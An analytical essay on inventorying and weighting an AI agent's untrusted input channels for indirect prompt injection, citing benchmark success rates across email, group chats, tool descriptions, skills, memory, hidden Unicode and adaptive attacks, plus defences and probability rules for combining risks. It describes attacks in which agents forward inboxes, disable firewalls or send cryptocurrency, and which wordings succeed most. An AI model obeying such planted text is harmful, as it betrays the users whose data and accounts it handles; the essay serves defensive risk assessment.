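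A workable compromise is to count each source as one channel, but split a source when its parts would get different weights. Email from strangers and email from colleagues differ in exposure, and perhaps in how readily the model follows them, so they should be two channels. Splitting every source in the first table by its groups of writers gives eight channels.

Splitting a channel in two doesn't change the weighted total if the weights are correct. Say the inbox receives 100 planted messages a year. Strangers send 98 of them, and the model follows 1% of those messages. The other two come from colleagues' hijacked accounts, and the model follows half of those messages. That makes 0.98 + 1 = 1.98 successful attacks a year. Treating the inbox as one channel with a success rate of 1.98% gives the same figure. The plain channel count rises from one to two, though the assistant hasn't changed.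 The split is still useful because it shows that about half the successes come from 2% of the messages.

### Making the inventory

The inventory should start from the agent's context, because a list of connected services is incomplete. The owner can save the agent's prompts from some typical tasks and trace where each stretch of text came from. This turns up text that few people think of as input, such as file names and error messages. Nguyen and colleagues call a surface static if the attacker's text is in place before the task begins, and dynamic if it appears while the agent works, for example in a program's output. Seven of their 12 types of surface are dynamic, so an owner who only looked through the agent's folders would miss them.

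Saved prompts show only what happened in those tasks, so the owner also has to go through the tools that the agent didn't call. It is hard to know when such a list is complete. Moshtari, Okutan and Mirakhorli (2021), in *A Grounded Theory Based Approach to Characterize Software Attack Surfaces*, listed entry points, targets and attack mechanisms for ordinary software from 1,444 vulnerability reports and catalogued weaknesses. They stopped reading reports on a type of flaw once new ones added nothing about the attack surface. They found 254 components that were missing from earlier research, which suggests that lists made from general knowledge leave out a lot.

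For each item on the list, the owner then asks who can write to it. Zhang and colleagues grade an attacker's control as high, medium or low. It is high if anyone can write without logging in, or if the text arrives in a published software package. It is medium if the attacker needs an account or a role on some platform, and low if the attacker needs access to the machine itself. Most web pages would rate high, and a team's chat would rate medium. These grades are much coarser than a number of hostile attempts per year, but an owner can assign them without data on attacks.

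Anyone counting channels needs to trace stored data back to its first author. Zhang and colleagues distinguish the source that an attacker controls from the medium that delivers it. An attacker who publishes a malicious web page doesn't have to break into the search engine that finds it, and the page is no safer after the user saves a copy. By this reasoning, "local files" is mostly a medium. A report that the user wrote is not an untrusted channel, but a downloaded manual is, and so is a colleague's spreadsheet with product descriptions pasted from a supplier's website. The record should also include everyone who could have edited the data later, since one of them may be harmful even if the first author is not.

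The inventory should also record whether the agent reads the item automatically, like an inbox checked every hour, or on request, like most web pages. Some text arrives before the user asks for anything. For example, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a program requests an MCP server's lists of tools, data resources and prompt templates when it first connects.

The last check is whether an attacker's words can reach the tool's output. MCPSEC flagged 143 tools from their descriptions, and Zhang and colleagues ran all of them with harmless data. In 104 cases outside content reached the output, either word for word or in a rearranged form that could still carry an instruction. Another 20 tools passed on only metadata, and 19 passed on nothing from outside. A tool that returns only a number or a fixed status code can come off the list. When outside text didn't get through,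 the tool's ordinary work had usually discarded it. This isn't a sign of good defences, because 132 of the 143 tools did nothing to clean the text.

### Cases that are easy to miscount

Even the sender's address doesn't fully separate colleagues' mail from strangers'. A colleague may forward a stranger's message, or an attacker may have taken over the colleague's account. Mail from colleagues therefore still carries some exposure, though it is low.

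A customer database can contain untrusted input even if only staff can log in and the company's security policy lists it as trusted. If the "comments" column comes from a form on the public website, anyone can write to that column, and it belongs in the inventory as a public channel. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) classifies indirect injections along nine dimensions. One is the policy's label for the source, because an attacker who plants text in a source labelled trusted may escape the restrictions that apply to untrusted input.

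Some tools that appear only to send data out also bring text in. For example, the Slack MCP server's tool for renaming a user group may return the group's full record, including a description that somebody else wrote earlier. Zhang and colleagues inferred this path from the tool's description and confirmed it in the source code, but couldn't run it because that requires a paid workspace and special permissions. An inventory that covered only tools with "read" or "search" in their names would miss it.

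Tool descriptions and tool outputs have different authors, so one tool can be two channels. For a mail tool, the developer of the MCP server writes the description, and the people who send the mail write the output. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, explains that a malicious description enters the context before the user's first message. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) treats the two as separate surfaces and compares them by placing an identical injection in one or the other. A description counts as an untrusted channel if a third party's server supplies it, but not if the assistant's own developer wrote it. The third party may be able to change the text long after the owner approved it.

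Skills are packages of instructions and code that an owner installs to teach an agent a new task. They are hard to classify because the agent is supposed to follow them. A skill should count as untrusted if somebody other than the owner can alter it, which is usually true of skills from a public registry. *AgentFlow* (2026) cites studies in which malicious behaviour was spread across a skill's prompts, code and configuration files, so reading the instructions alone isn't enough to establish that a skill is safe. A skill may also open further channels. For example, one that checks flight prices makes the agent read travel websites.

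An agent writes its memory from things it has already read, so memory carried between sessions adds a new path for untrusted input but no new group of writers. If the agent summarises a stranger's email into its notes, an instruction planted in that email can come back weeks later in a session where nobody opened the inbox. The inventory should list memory separately and give the email's sender as its original author. If several users share one memory, each of them is a writer. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack called MINJA, in which an ordinary user with no direct access to the memory asks questions that lead the agent to store malicious records, which it later retrieves while working for somebody else.

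Messages from other agents need the same tracing. If a research agent browses the web and sends its findings to the office assistant, the public can indirectly write to the assistant. Summarising may remove a planted instruction, but Shahriar and colleagues cite an attack in which the instruction copies itself from agent to agent. They also cite an attack that rewrites messages in transit, so the connection between the agents needs its own entry if an outsider could tamper with it.

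The definition of a channel refers to text, but images can also carry attacks. An attacker can write words in a picture, and Shahriar and colleagues also describe small pixel changes to a desktop wallpaper or social media image that hijack an agent when it takes a screenshot for an unrelated task. A text filter would not detect these changes. Counting channels by source is nearly unworkable for an agent that works from screenshots, because one screenshot can show an email, a web page and an advertisement at once. The inventory for such an agent has to list whatever can appear on the screen.

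### How researchers divide the entry points

Published taxonomies could save an owner some of this work, but their categories differ. Shahriar and colleagues list eight entry points: the user's query, the system prompt, retrieved documents, observations of the environment, tool responses, messages between agents, persistent memory, and the agent's reflections on its work. *Risky-Bench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses five: user instructions, the external environment, memory, feedback from tools that don't interact with that environment, and the agent's codebase. Zhao and colleagues' benchmark has seven surfaces, all places where a third party could plant text.

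A stranger's email would probably be a tool response in the first of these schemes and part of the environment in the second. Both schemes sort text by where it enters the agent, not by who wrote it, so neither separates a stranger's email from a colleague's. An owner could check all eight entry points without noticing the public form that feeds the customer database.

Two taxonomies come closer to recording exposure. Zheng and colleagues rank their surfaces by the access an attacker needs, with exposed inputs lowest, then the agent's memory and tool outputs, then its governing instructions. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list typical preconditions for each type of attack, such as being able to change a document collection before the agent indexes it, or a memory that others can write to. Both taxonomies describe attacks in general, so the agent's owner still has to find out who meets the preconditions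 in a particular installation.

Researchers have studied some entry points far more than others. Shahriar and colleagues found 74 papers on threats to agents that described an attack through a specific entry point, and counted some papers under more than one. The user's query and the system prompt accounted for 56.8% of the papers, though neither is an untrusted channel in the sense used here. Tool responses appeared in 24 papers, observations of the environment in 20, retrieved documents in 17 and messages between agents in 5, while none described an attack through the agent's reflections. They suggest that convenience explains much of the pattern, since testing a chat prompt requires no tools, memory or second agent.

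Benchmarks are even more concentrated. Of the 25 benchmark papers in the survey, 14 covered tool responses, one covered persistent memory and none covered messages between agents. Chu's survey, which divides agents into seven layers, has a similar slant, with 27 entries in the layer where agents run tools and 12 in the surrounding ecosystem of servers, skills and packages. One person did all of that sorting, so small differences between the counts mean little. An owner who wants a measured attack success rate for memory or for another agent's messages will find very few published, though a low number of papers doesn't show that attackers neglect a channel.

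### Agent bills of materials

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a program's components, with their versions and dependencies. Companies use it to check quickly whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. Several groups have proposed an equivalent for agents, and it would be a natural place to list their channels.

The proposals differ in what they record. *Inspect with AgBOM*, from the security non-profit OWASP, describes a record of an agent's tools and models, each component's author and version, and the external services and data sources the agent uses. This record extends existing formats for ordinary software. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) gives each installed skill a content hash (a fingerprint that changes if the file does) and lists its permissions, dependencies and trust score. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) focuses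 on what an MCP server presents to the agent, including the tool descriptions and whether a tool acts as a source or a sink. *AgentFlow* argues that the list should also show relations, such as which tools reach which resources and how information passes through memory.

Chu's version specifies its fields in the most detail. It requires the name, version and permissions of every tool, a hash of the system prompt, and a note of whether the prompt came from the developer, the operator or a template. A hash of the agent's initial memory is optional. These fields would show that a prompt or tool had changed, but none of them records who can write to the mailbox that a tool reads. OWASP's record of authorship has a similar limit, since it would identify who wrote a mail connector but not who wrote the mail.

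Dutta and Moharir's *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) comes closest. Its format includes trust labels for the sources an agent retrieves documents from, and a field for the boundaries of trusted input. Dutta and Moharir filled it in for 13 open-source agents and compared it with older formats on 16 capabilities. It covered 14 of them, while the formats for software, AI systems and machine learning models covered between 1 and 2. That gap is unsurprising, because most of the 16 are things only a format designed for agents would record. A trust label also gives the owner's conclusion without the reason for it. "Untrusted" could describe both a source that anybody can write to and one that only forty employees can, even though their exposures are very different.

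Dutta and Moharir also tested whether comparing two versions of the record would catch risky changes to an agent. They made 33 changes, such as adding a tool, removing an approval step or making memory more persistent, and the comparison caught them all. The kinds of change they list don't include opening an existing source to new writers. If a company makes one of its private code repositories public, anyone with an account could post an issue for the office assistant to read. The assistant's tools, permissions and data sources stay the same, so the two records would match unless somebody remembered to edit the trust label.

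## How attack success differs from channel to channel

An inventory lists an agent's channels and who can write to them, but to weight a channel, the agent's owner also needs to know how often attacks through it succeed. Early agent benchmarks were little help because they usually tested one kind of channel and treated the result as a property of the model. According to Nguyen and colleagues, InjecAgent planted text in the outputs of simulated tools and followed the agent for a single step, Agent Security Bench covered more types of attack but in scripted settings, and WASP let agents browse whole websites but planted text only on the pages. Several studies from 2026 deliberately vary the channel.

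### Seven surfaces on a live agent

In their LivePI benchmark, Zhao and colleagues attacked OpenClaw through seven surfaces. Three were group chats on WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack. The others were email, a to-do list saved on the agent's machine, a public programming tutorial, and a link to a code repository. The attacker had five possible goals, including forwarding a summary of the user's inbox, switching off the machine's firewall and sending cryptocurrency.

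For email, the to-do list and the tutorial, the researchers combined each goal with the same ten ways of wording an attack, which made 50 cases per surface. In the chats they simply posted each goal as a message to the agent, which made 15 cases across the three services. The repository link had only four cases. These are the success rates for each model:

| Surface | Cases | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
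|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chats | 15 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Email | 50 | 2% | 6% | 20% | 6% | 12% |
| To-do list | 50 | 0% | 12% | 34% | 50% | 30% |
| Repository link | 4 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tutorial | 50 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| All cases | 169 | 10.7% | 16.6% | 27.2% | 27.8% | 29.6% |

Attacks through group chats succeeded most often, although they were the bluntest. The attacker's account had never been paired with the agent and couldn't message it outside the group, but OpenClaw's default settings let any member of a group address it. Zhao and colleagues read OpenClaw's code to find out why every message worked. OpenClaw put group messages into the context with the user role, as it did its owner's requests, but marked email and web pages as tool results. The model therefore had no reliable way to tell a stranger in the group from the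 owner.

The 100% applies to how one version of OpenClaw handled group messages, and another agent that reads the same Slack channel through a tool might do much better. The researchers consider the role one of the main causes, but measuring its contribution would take an experiment that changed only the role. The role might not explain everything, since Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell found that the style of a text influenced models more than its role tags.

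Unlike the other attacks, the repository attacks didn't need the model to follow a planted instruction. The user had asked the agent to install a stranger's package, and the package contained harmful code that ran as soon as the agent imported it. A filter that looks for suspicious instructions would have found nothing. All four attempts succeeded, but a sample that small is compatible with a true success rate as low as 40%, using the usual 95% confidence interval. Zhao and colleagues treat the row as a warning about severity, not as an estimate of how common such failures are.

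The three surfaces with 50 cases make the best comparison, because the attacks used the same wording. GLM-5 followed 6% of the planted emails and half of the planted to-do items. The user's request may explain part of that gap. In the email tests, the user asked the agent to check the five latest messages and reply, while in the to-do tests the user asked it to complete every item in order, so a planted item looked like part of the job. In the tutorial tests, the user also asked the agent to follow the steps, but an order to forward the inbox is out of place in a guide to installing a programming language, and four of the five models never obeyed such an order there.

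Attacks can succeed very often when the user tells an agent to follow the instructions in a document. *An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs* (Wu, Wu and Zheng, 2025) tested custom versions of ChatGPT with requests that broke OpenAI's rules, such as asking for a violent picture or a listing of system files. The requests succeeded 40.5% of the time when typed into the chat, 92.2% when placed in another application that ChatGPT could read, and 95.4% when placed in an uploaded file. A request counted as successful if any of three tries worked. The testers had told the assistant to carry out what the outside text said, so the two higher rates are better evidence about users who tell an agent to do whatever a file says than about text that an agent comes across while doing something else.

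LivePI's overall rates depend on how many cases each surface has. Email, the to-do list and the tutorial supply 150 of the 169 cases because ten wordings suited them, not because attackers use them more. If every row of the table counted equally, Claude Opus 4.6's overall rate would be 30.4% instead of 10.7%. The low rates are also imprecise, since zero successes in 50 cases is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. LivePI acknowledges that repeated runs would make the uncertainty clearer.

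Zhao and colleagues then added two defences and repeated the test with GPT-5.3-Codex. One scanned incoming text for suspicious patterns. The other compared each tool call with a set of rules before it ran, and could allow it, block it or hold it for a person to approve. No attack reached its goal on any surface. In 899 tool calls from ordinary tasks, the rules held eight and blocked one. The researchers had written seven of the rules specifically for the resources their attacks targeted, and they don't claim that the defence would work as well elsewhere. Still, checks on tool calls can lower the attack success rate on every channel at once, even if the model is just as likely to follow malicious instructions as before.

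### The same text in two places

On a live agent, the channel, the user's request and the position of the planted text tend to change together. A simulated environment makes it easier to change one at a time. AgentDojo (Debenedetti et al., 2024), a widely used simulated environment, has four suites of tasks, set in a bank, a Slack workspace, a travel service and an office. Each suite has its own tools, user tasks and attacker goals.

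Each AgentDojo test pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal. For example, the user might ask the agent to pay a bill, while text the agent reads during the task tells it to send money to a different account. The agent's actions change the simulated world, so a payment changes the balance. Afterwards, a program inspects the final state and the record of tool calls to see whether the attacker's goal was achieved. AgentDojo also checks whether the agent finished the user's task. Without that second check, a defence could get a perfect score by stopping the agent from doing anything.

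In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues gave the agent one additional tool that the attacker controlled. They placed the planted text either in the tool's output, which the model reads after calling it, or in the tool's description, which the model reads before deciding what to call. The text was identical down to the last byte, and so were the user's task, the attacker's goal and the check for success. They tested 13 models on all four suites, with 6,830 attempts in total. The table gives rates averaged over the suites:

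| Model | Text in tool output | Text in tool description |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 8.8% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 29.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.9% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.3% | 6.7% |
| Average of all 13 | 37.5% | 31.5% |

Each of the four models in the table is much more vulnerable through one channel than the other, but which channel that is depends on the model. An owner who relied on the averages would give the two channels nearly equal weights, which would be badly wrong for all four.

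In 35 of the 78 possible pairs of models (44.9%), the safer model became the less safe one when the text moved from the output to the description. Two unrelated rankings would disagree on about half of the pairs, so a model's rank on one channel was almost no help in predicting its rank on the other. In the banking and office suites, 55.1% and 57.7% of the pairs changed order.

These reversals are large in only some models. Sakib and colleagues calculated how much testing tool outputs alone would underestimate attack success through each model's more vulnerable channel. The average was 9.1 percentage points but the median was only 1.4, because many models were either more vulnerable through outputs or only slightly less so. Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.4 account for most of the average, which falls to 2.1 points without them.

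Someone testing only tool outputs would have picked these two models as the safest. They were the only ones that averaged below 10% on tool outputs, and both were well above 10% on descriptions. Their makers may have trained them against the attacks that benchmarks usually contain, but the study didn't test this.

A defence can have the same blind spot. The researchers tried three of AgentDojo's published defences with three models on the banking suite:

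| Defence | Text in tool output | Text in tool description | User's tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1% | 51.1% | 64.6% |
| Repeating the user's request | 10.4% | 54.6% | 72.9% |
| Marking where untrusted text starts and ends | 17.4% | 53.9% | 68.8% |
| Hiding tools the task doesn't seem to need | 0.0% | 0.0% | 27.1% |

Repeating the user's request cut successful attacks through tool outputs by more than two fifths but did not usefully reduce attacks through tool descriptions. Hiding tools stopped both kinds of attack, but the agent then completed fewer than half as many of its users' tasks. An owner who installed the first defence and lowered every channel's weight in proportion would underestimate the risk from tool descriptions.

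The comparison covers only two channels and mostly one style of attack. Far fewer people can change a mail tool's description than can send it mail. A 74.6% success rate through tool descriptions is alarming if an agent loads tools from strangers' servers, but matters little if the agent's owner wrote all the tools.

### Sixteen channels and one model

The most detailed list of channels among these studies comes from the Chinese technology company Tencent. In *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested an open-source agent program with a single model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. They planted 35 different goals in 16 channels, using 13 wordings for each goal. They delivered every attack twice, once as plain text and once inside a real file of the right type, such as a calendar entry or a spreadsheet, from which software extracted the text. That made 14,560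 runs, or 455 for each channel in each form. They replaced the tools that could do harm with harmless copies that only recorded the agent's calls.

Here are ten of the 16 channels, with success judged by fixed rules:

| Channel | As plain text | As a file |
|---|---|---|
| Skills | 14.3% | 16.0% |
| Chat messages | 9.5% | 1.3% |
| Translations | 7.9% | 8.8% |
| Calendar events | 7.7% | 4.2% |
| Documents | 5.5% | 7.3% |
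| Web pages | 5.1% | 4.4% |
| Spreadsheets | 3.5% | 5.3% |
| Email headers | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Log files | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Hidden Unicode characters | 0.0% | 25.5% |

Skills stand out in both forms, which makes sense because an agent loads a skill in order to follow it. Most other channels have attack success rates between about 2% and 9%. With 455 runs, a 5% rate is uncertain by about two points in either direction, so the table supports a distinction between skills and nearly every other channel but doesn't show whether web pages are riskier than spreadsheets.

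Hidden Unicode is text that a computer stores but doesn't display. Attacks written in it never worked when the researchers supplied them as plain text, but had the highest success rate of all when the agent's software extracted them from a file. For chat messages, the success rate fell from 9.5% as plain text to 1.3% when the agent's software processed them. The model was the same in both cases, so the differences come from what the software did to the text before the model received it. An owner who swaps one PDF reader for another could change a channel's success rate without noticing.

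The definition of success matters even more than the form. Three of the 35 goals only required the agent to output a particular string, while the other 32 required a harmful action such as sending an email or running a command. Ying and colleagues also had a language model judge every run, and by that measure attacks succeeded 35.7% of the time for the output goals and 2.5% of the time for the action goals. The three output goals therefore produced more than half of all the successes. Most of the rates in the table are probably too high for an owner who mainly worries that the assistant will leak files. The higher figure is relevant if the assistant writes summaries that people act on.

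The measured attack success rate also depends on the judge and on whether runs finish. Nguyen and colleagues compared their automatic judge, GPT-4o-mini, with human reviewers on a sample that deliberately included many difficult cases. The judge missed 24 of the 60 runs in which the reviewers thought the agent had complied with the attack. They also found that Claude Sonnet 4.6's low rate of 3.2% came from runs that had stopped early because they hit a spending limit. An agent can't complete an attack after it stops working, so this low rate isn't evidence of resistance.

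### Attackers who adapt

All the experiments so far used attacks that the researchers had written in advance. *AutoPI* (2026), which describes an automated attacker, observes that most published success rates still come from such fixed sets. These rates are averages over the wordings the researchers included, so they can understate the success of an attacker who knows which wording works best. In the plain-text half of Ying and colleagues' test, attacks succeeded 5.1% of the time overall. The best wording, which pretended that the user's task was already finished, succeeded 16.6% of the time, about three times the average. The worst, which told the model to ignore its earlier instructions, succeeded 0.2% of the time.

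An adaptive attacker watches how the agent responds and rewrites the attack until it works. This attacker can also use the best attack in a fixed set, so its success rate is a lower bound on what the attacker can achieve against the same agent doing the same task. Work on defences has repeatedly shown that the true rate can be much higher. Zhan and colleagues got past all eight defences they tested in 2025, and Nasr and colleagues got past all twelve of theirs in 2026.

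*Divide and Inject* (2026) describes an attack of this kind. The attack splits the instruction into fragments, hides them in 2,000 to 16,000 tokens of filler, and uses feedback on what the agent did to improve the next version. The researchers tested it on seven models in email, GitHub and Slack, with 27 combinations of user's task and attacker's goal in each setting. LivePI's attacks had fixed wordings, so the 2% success rate it reports for Claude Opus 4.6 through email may not hold for an attacker who keeps revising the attack.

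The two studies also differ in how Slack messages reach the model. The agent in *Divide and Inject* fetches them with a tool, while OpenClaw passed them on as the user's words. Two channels with the same name may therefore need different weights.

A success rate also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. If one attempt in fifty works and failures have no consequences, an attacker who can send a hundred emails will probably succeed at least once, unless the attempts all fail for the same reason. *AutoPI* therefore reports success as a function of the number of attempts, and argues that every published rate should be accompanied by the number allowed. The appropriate number differs between channels. An attacker can send new versions of a message to a mailbox all week, but may have only one chance to tamper with a supplier's monthly price list before somebody notices.

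Companies that build models have begun to use tests drawn from real attackers' work. One of these, Agent Red Teaming (ART), grew out of a public competition with 1.8 million submissions against several leading agents. According to Zhao and colleagues, it has become one of the industry's standard private benchmarks for prompt injection. Its organisers keep most of it secret so that companies can't train their models on the answers, and the small public part no longer works against leading models. The secrecy makes the score more trustworthy, but it also prevents outsiders from breaking down the successful attacks by channel.

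Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the safety report published with those models, includes ART results. It also covers adaptive attacks on agents that write code, operate a computer or browse the web. Separating the attacks by setting helps someone choose a model for one of those jobs, but it is too coarse for weighting channels because each setting combines several. A coding agent reads source files, error messages, package descriptions and strangers' bug reports, and a single rate for coding can't show which of these the owner should worry about.

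OpenAI's figures show that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injection attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). Indirect attacks therefore succeeded almost 300 times as often, at 2.87% against 0.01%, which suggests that instructions in outside content remain the harder problem. The 2.87% rate would be reassuring if each test gave a skilled attacker a hundred tries, but much less so if each test was a single try of an attack from a fixed list.

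The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) explains how the security company Gray Swan tested a model against Shade, a trained attacking model. Gray Swan collected 85 recordings of coding agents and personal assistants at work, and chose a place in each where an attacker might plant text. Shade wrote the attack, and the model under test continued from that point. Every place had to accept text of any length from any outsider, which ruled out file names, subject lines and anything only colleagues can edit. The result therefore describes the most exposed channels and would be a poor guide to the others.

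Shade had also learned its methods by attacking Claude models. The Beam report therefore warns against comparing results across models, because an attacker may do worse against a model it hasn't practised on. Adaptive tests partly share the problem of fixed attacks, since their success rates depend on which models the attacker adapted to.

Real attackers may also be less capable than these tests assume. Most can't watch the agent at work, as the entrants in Dziemian and colleagues' competition could, and many will send the same message to everybody. Tests with fixed attacks give a reasonable picture of careless mass attacks, while tests with adaptive attacks do the same for an attacker who has chosen a particular victim. An agent's owner may need both success rates, and a separate estimate of how many attempts to expect from each kind of attacker.

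### Whether a weight belongs to the channel, the model or the pair

An attack's success rate depends on more than the channel alone or the model alone. Security teams therefore can't publish one table of weights where the owner of any agent could look up email or web pages. Rates also differ between channels of the same agent, so a count of channels needs to be corrected for them.

LivePI contradicts both ideas, even on just the surfaces where the attacks had the same wording. GPT-5.3-Codex was more vulnerable than GLM-5 through email (20% of attacks succeeded, versus 6%) but less vulnerable through the to-do list (34% versus 50%). A fixed rate for each channel, scaled up or down for each model, can't reproduce that reversal.

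Sakib and colleagues tested whether the effect of the channel differs from one language model to another. They first fitted a statistical model in which the chance of success depended separately on the language model, the suite, the attacker's goal and the channel. Then they let the channel's effect vary by language model. The fit improved by far more than chance could explain, with a likelihood-ratio statistic of 1,036.4 for 12 additional parameters, where a value above about 21 would be significant at the usual 5% level. Attempts that share a task aren't fully independent, which may inflate the statistic, but this probably doesn't account for so large an effect. The channel alone explained almost none of the variation. So the success rate used in a channel's weight is specific to the combination of channel and language model.

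Knowing the model and the channel isn't always enough to predict how often attacks succeed. In the same data, the combination of model and attacker's goal explained even more of the variation than the combination of model and channel. Success also depended on the agent's job. Averaged over the 13 models, attacks through tool outputs succeeded 58.2% of the time in the Slack suite and 10.2% in the office suite. GPT-4o was far more vulnerable through outputs than through descriptions in the Slack suite (92.0% against 12.0%), but slightly less so in the travel suite (45.7% against 51.4%).

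Some of what an owner learns about a pair carries over to new work. Sakib and colleagues used three suites to predict which of the two channels would be worse for each model in the fourth, and were right in 40 of 52 cases. Attacks through the predicted channel succeeded 44.0% of the time on average, compared with 37.5% for always using the output and 46.5% for always knowing the worse channel. The improvement is uncertain because there were only 13 models, and its confidence interval includes zero. The pattern didn't carry over to models from a provider that the researchers had left out, so results from one company's models can't replace tests of another's.

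The program around the model also has a large effect. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 attacks that had worked against models running in a simple agent with only a command line. They repeated these attacks with the same models and tasks in two commercial coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI. Only 102 (22.4%) still worked. The success rate ranged from 9.3% for GPT-5-Nano in Codex CLI to 35.7% for Gemini-3-Flash-Preview in Claude Code. Some drop is expected because they repeated only successful attacks, a few of which will have succeeded by luck, but luck alone probably doesn't explain the loss of more than three quarters.

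The office assistant's owner therefore can't use the 7.7% that Ying and colleagues measured for calendar events as the success rate for the assistant's calendar. They measured it on DeepSeek V4 Flash in one agent program, with a mix of goals that included three easy ones. The owner would do better to send the assistant some test invitations with harmless planted instructions and count how often it tries to act on them. The record should name the model, the version of the agent program, the user's request, the attacker's goal and the number of attempts. The test should be repeated when the model changes, because the new model may be safer overall but worse at resisting calendar invitations.

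An owner who can't run such tests can still learn from published ones. If the agent gives a channel's text the user's role, or is supposed to follow what it reads there, as with skills, it is sensible to assume a high success rate for any model until a test shows otherwise. For ordinary email, documents and web pages, published rates vary so much that the owner should try a low and a high value and see whether the decision changes.

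## What adding a channel does to the total risk

Suppose the office assistant's owner has tested all five channels and knows roughly how often attacks succeed through each. The owner still has to combine those rates into one figure for the whole assistant, and the rule for combining them decides how much a sixth channel seems to add. Let p₁, p₂ and so on be the chance that an attack through each channel succeeds during some period, such as one task or one year. There are four obvious rules:

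| Rule | Total for n channels | What a new channel with chance p adds |
|---|---|---|
| Plain count | n | 1 |
| Weighted sum | p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ | p |
| Maximum | the largest p | p minus the old maximum, or nothing if p is smaller |
| Chance of at least one success, if channels are independent | 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ) | p(1 − R), where R is the old total |

The sum of the channels' success probabilities is the expected number of channels through which an attack succeeds. This holds even if attacks tend to succeed together, because expected values add whether or not the events are independent. The sum is a suitable measure when harm accumulates, for example when each success steals another payment. If the first success does most of the damage, as when an attacker copies the whole mailbox, the sum overstates the harm, and the owner needs the probability that at least one attack succeeds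 instead.

The maximum suits an attacker who gets one try and knows which channel is weakest. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib and colleagues calculate it for the two surfaces they tested, tool outputs and tool descriptions, and call it only a descriptive upper limit for those two. The maximum also fits Manadhata and colleagues' intuition that one opening rated 999 is worse than 1,000 openings rated 1, whereas a sum would rate the 1,000 openings as worse.

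### Limits that don't need independence

Even if we know nothing about how the channels are related, the chance of at least one success has limits:

largest p ≤ chance of at least one success ≤ the smaller of 1 and p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

The chance that at least one attack succeeds can't be below the largest p, because a success through the weakest channel is enough. It can't be above the sum of the p values, because the sum includes every success and counts an occasion twice if two attacks succeed on it. The chance equals the largest p if the other attacks succeed only when the one through the weakest channel does too. It equals the sum if no two attacks ever succeed on the same occasion.

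If the existing channels have a total risk of R, and an attack through the new channel succeeds with probability p independently of the others, then every attack fails with probability (1 − R)(1 − p). The total risk therefore rises from R to R + p(1 − R), since the new channel adds risk only when all the other attacks fail. Without independence, the increase could be anywhere from p − R (or zero, if R is larger than p) to p (or 1 − R, if that is smaller).

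With 200 planted invitations a year and a 1% success rate, the invented calendar's chance of at least one successful attack in a year is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 86.6%, if the attempts are independent. The invented price list's chance is about 5%. Connecting the price list to an assistant that already has the calendar raises the yearly risk from 86.6% to 87.3%, while connecting the calendar to an assistant that has only the price list raises it from about 5% to 87.3%. Under this rule, the risk a channel adds depends on what is already connected.

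An owner who is deciding which channels to close may see little point in removing the price list while the calendar is open. But if somebody later fixes the calendar, the price list becomes the main risk.

### The calculation with measured rates

Take Zhao and colleagues' success rates for email, the to-do list and the tutorial. With GPT-5.3-Codex, they were 20%, 34% and 0%. If the attacks are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.80 × 0.66 × 1.00 = 47%. The same calculation for all five models gives:

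| Model | Maximum | If independent | Sum | If independent, with group chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2% | 2% | 2% | 100% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 12% | 17% | 18% | 100% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 34% | 47% | 54% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30% | 51% | 62% | 100% |
| GLM-5 | 50% | 53% | 56% | 100% |

All five agents have the same three channels in the first three columns, but their combined rates range from 2% to 53%. For GPT-5.3-Codex, the tutorial increases the channel count without increasing the risk. Email adds 20 percentage points if it is the only channel, but 13 if the to-do list is already there. Group chat has a 100% rate, so adding it brings every model's combined rate to 100%, whether or not the channels are independent. Further channels can't raise the chance of at least one success, but they can raise the number of successes.

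These percentages are shares of test cases, not the odds that an assistant will suffer an attack. The 47% is the chance of at least one success if somebody plants one randomly chosen test attack in each of the three places and the agent reads all three. An estimate for a real assistant also needs each channel's exposure. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 are also fragile because they rest on a single success in 150 cases. The to-do list and the tutorial each had zero successes in 50 cases, which can't rule out a true rate of 7% for each. At that rate, the combined rate would be 15% instead of 2%.

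LivePI's overall rates don't measure the total risk. Weighting every row equally instead of every case raises GPT-5.3-Codex's rate from 27.2% to 50.8%, much as it raised Claude Opus 4.6's, but any average falls when the owner adds a safe channel. GPT-5.3-Codex averages 27% over email and the to-do list, and 18% once the tutorial is added, although the first two channels are as vulnerable as before.

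### Repeated attempts

The formula for several channels also works for several attempts through one channel. If each of k independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. At Claude Opus 4.6's 2% attack success rate for email, fifty such attempts would have about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

Whether the attempts are independent depends on where the 2% comes from. Zhao and colleagues tested fifty email cases, each a different combination of wording and goal, and one succeeded. If every case has a 2% chance of success, the 64% is right. But it may be that one case always works and the others never do. Then an attacker who sent all fifty would be certain to succeed, while one who picked a case at random and sent it fifty times would have a 2% chance. Running each case many times would distinguish the two explanations.

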